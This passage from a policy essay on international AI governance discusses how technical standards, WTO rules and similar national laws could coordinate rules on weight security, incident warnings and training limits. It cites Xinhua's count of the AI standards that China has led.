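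The comparison also leaves out China. Technical standards could bring Chinese and Western practice closer, because engineers can agree on a test method without a treaty between their governments. World Trade Organization rules generally expect members to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. According to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), China has led work on 78 international AI standards, but 49 concern particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing. The other 29 cover general subjects, including data governance and security, and Xinhua mentions none on training runs.

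Similar national laws may be enough for a rule that a country wants to keep whatever others do, such as a duty to guard model weights. They work less well for warnings, because identical laws in two countries can each require reports only to the home government. They work worst for training limits, because each legislature could repeal its limit as soon as it suspected that another country had stopped enforcing one, and no foreign government would have a right to inspect that country's data centres and prove the suspicion wrong.
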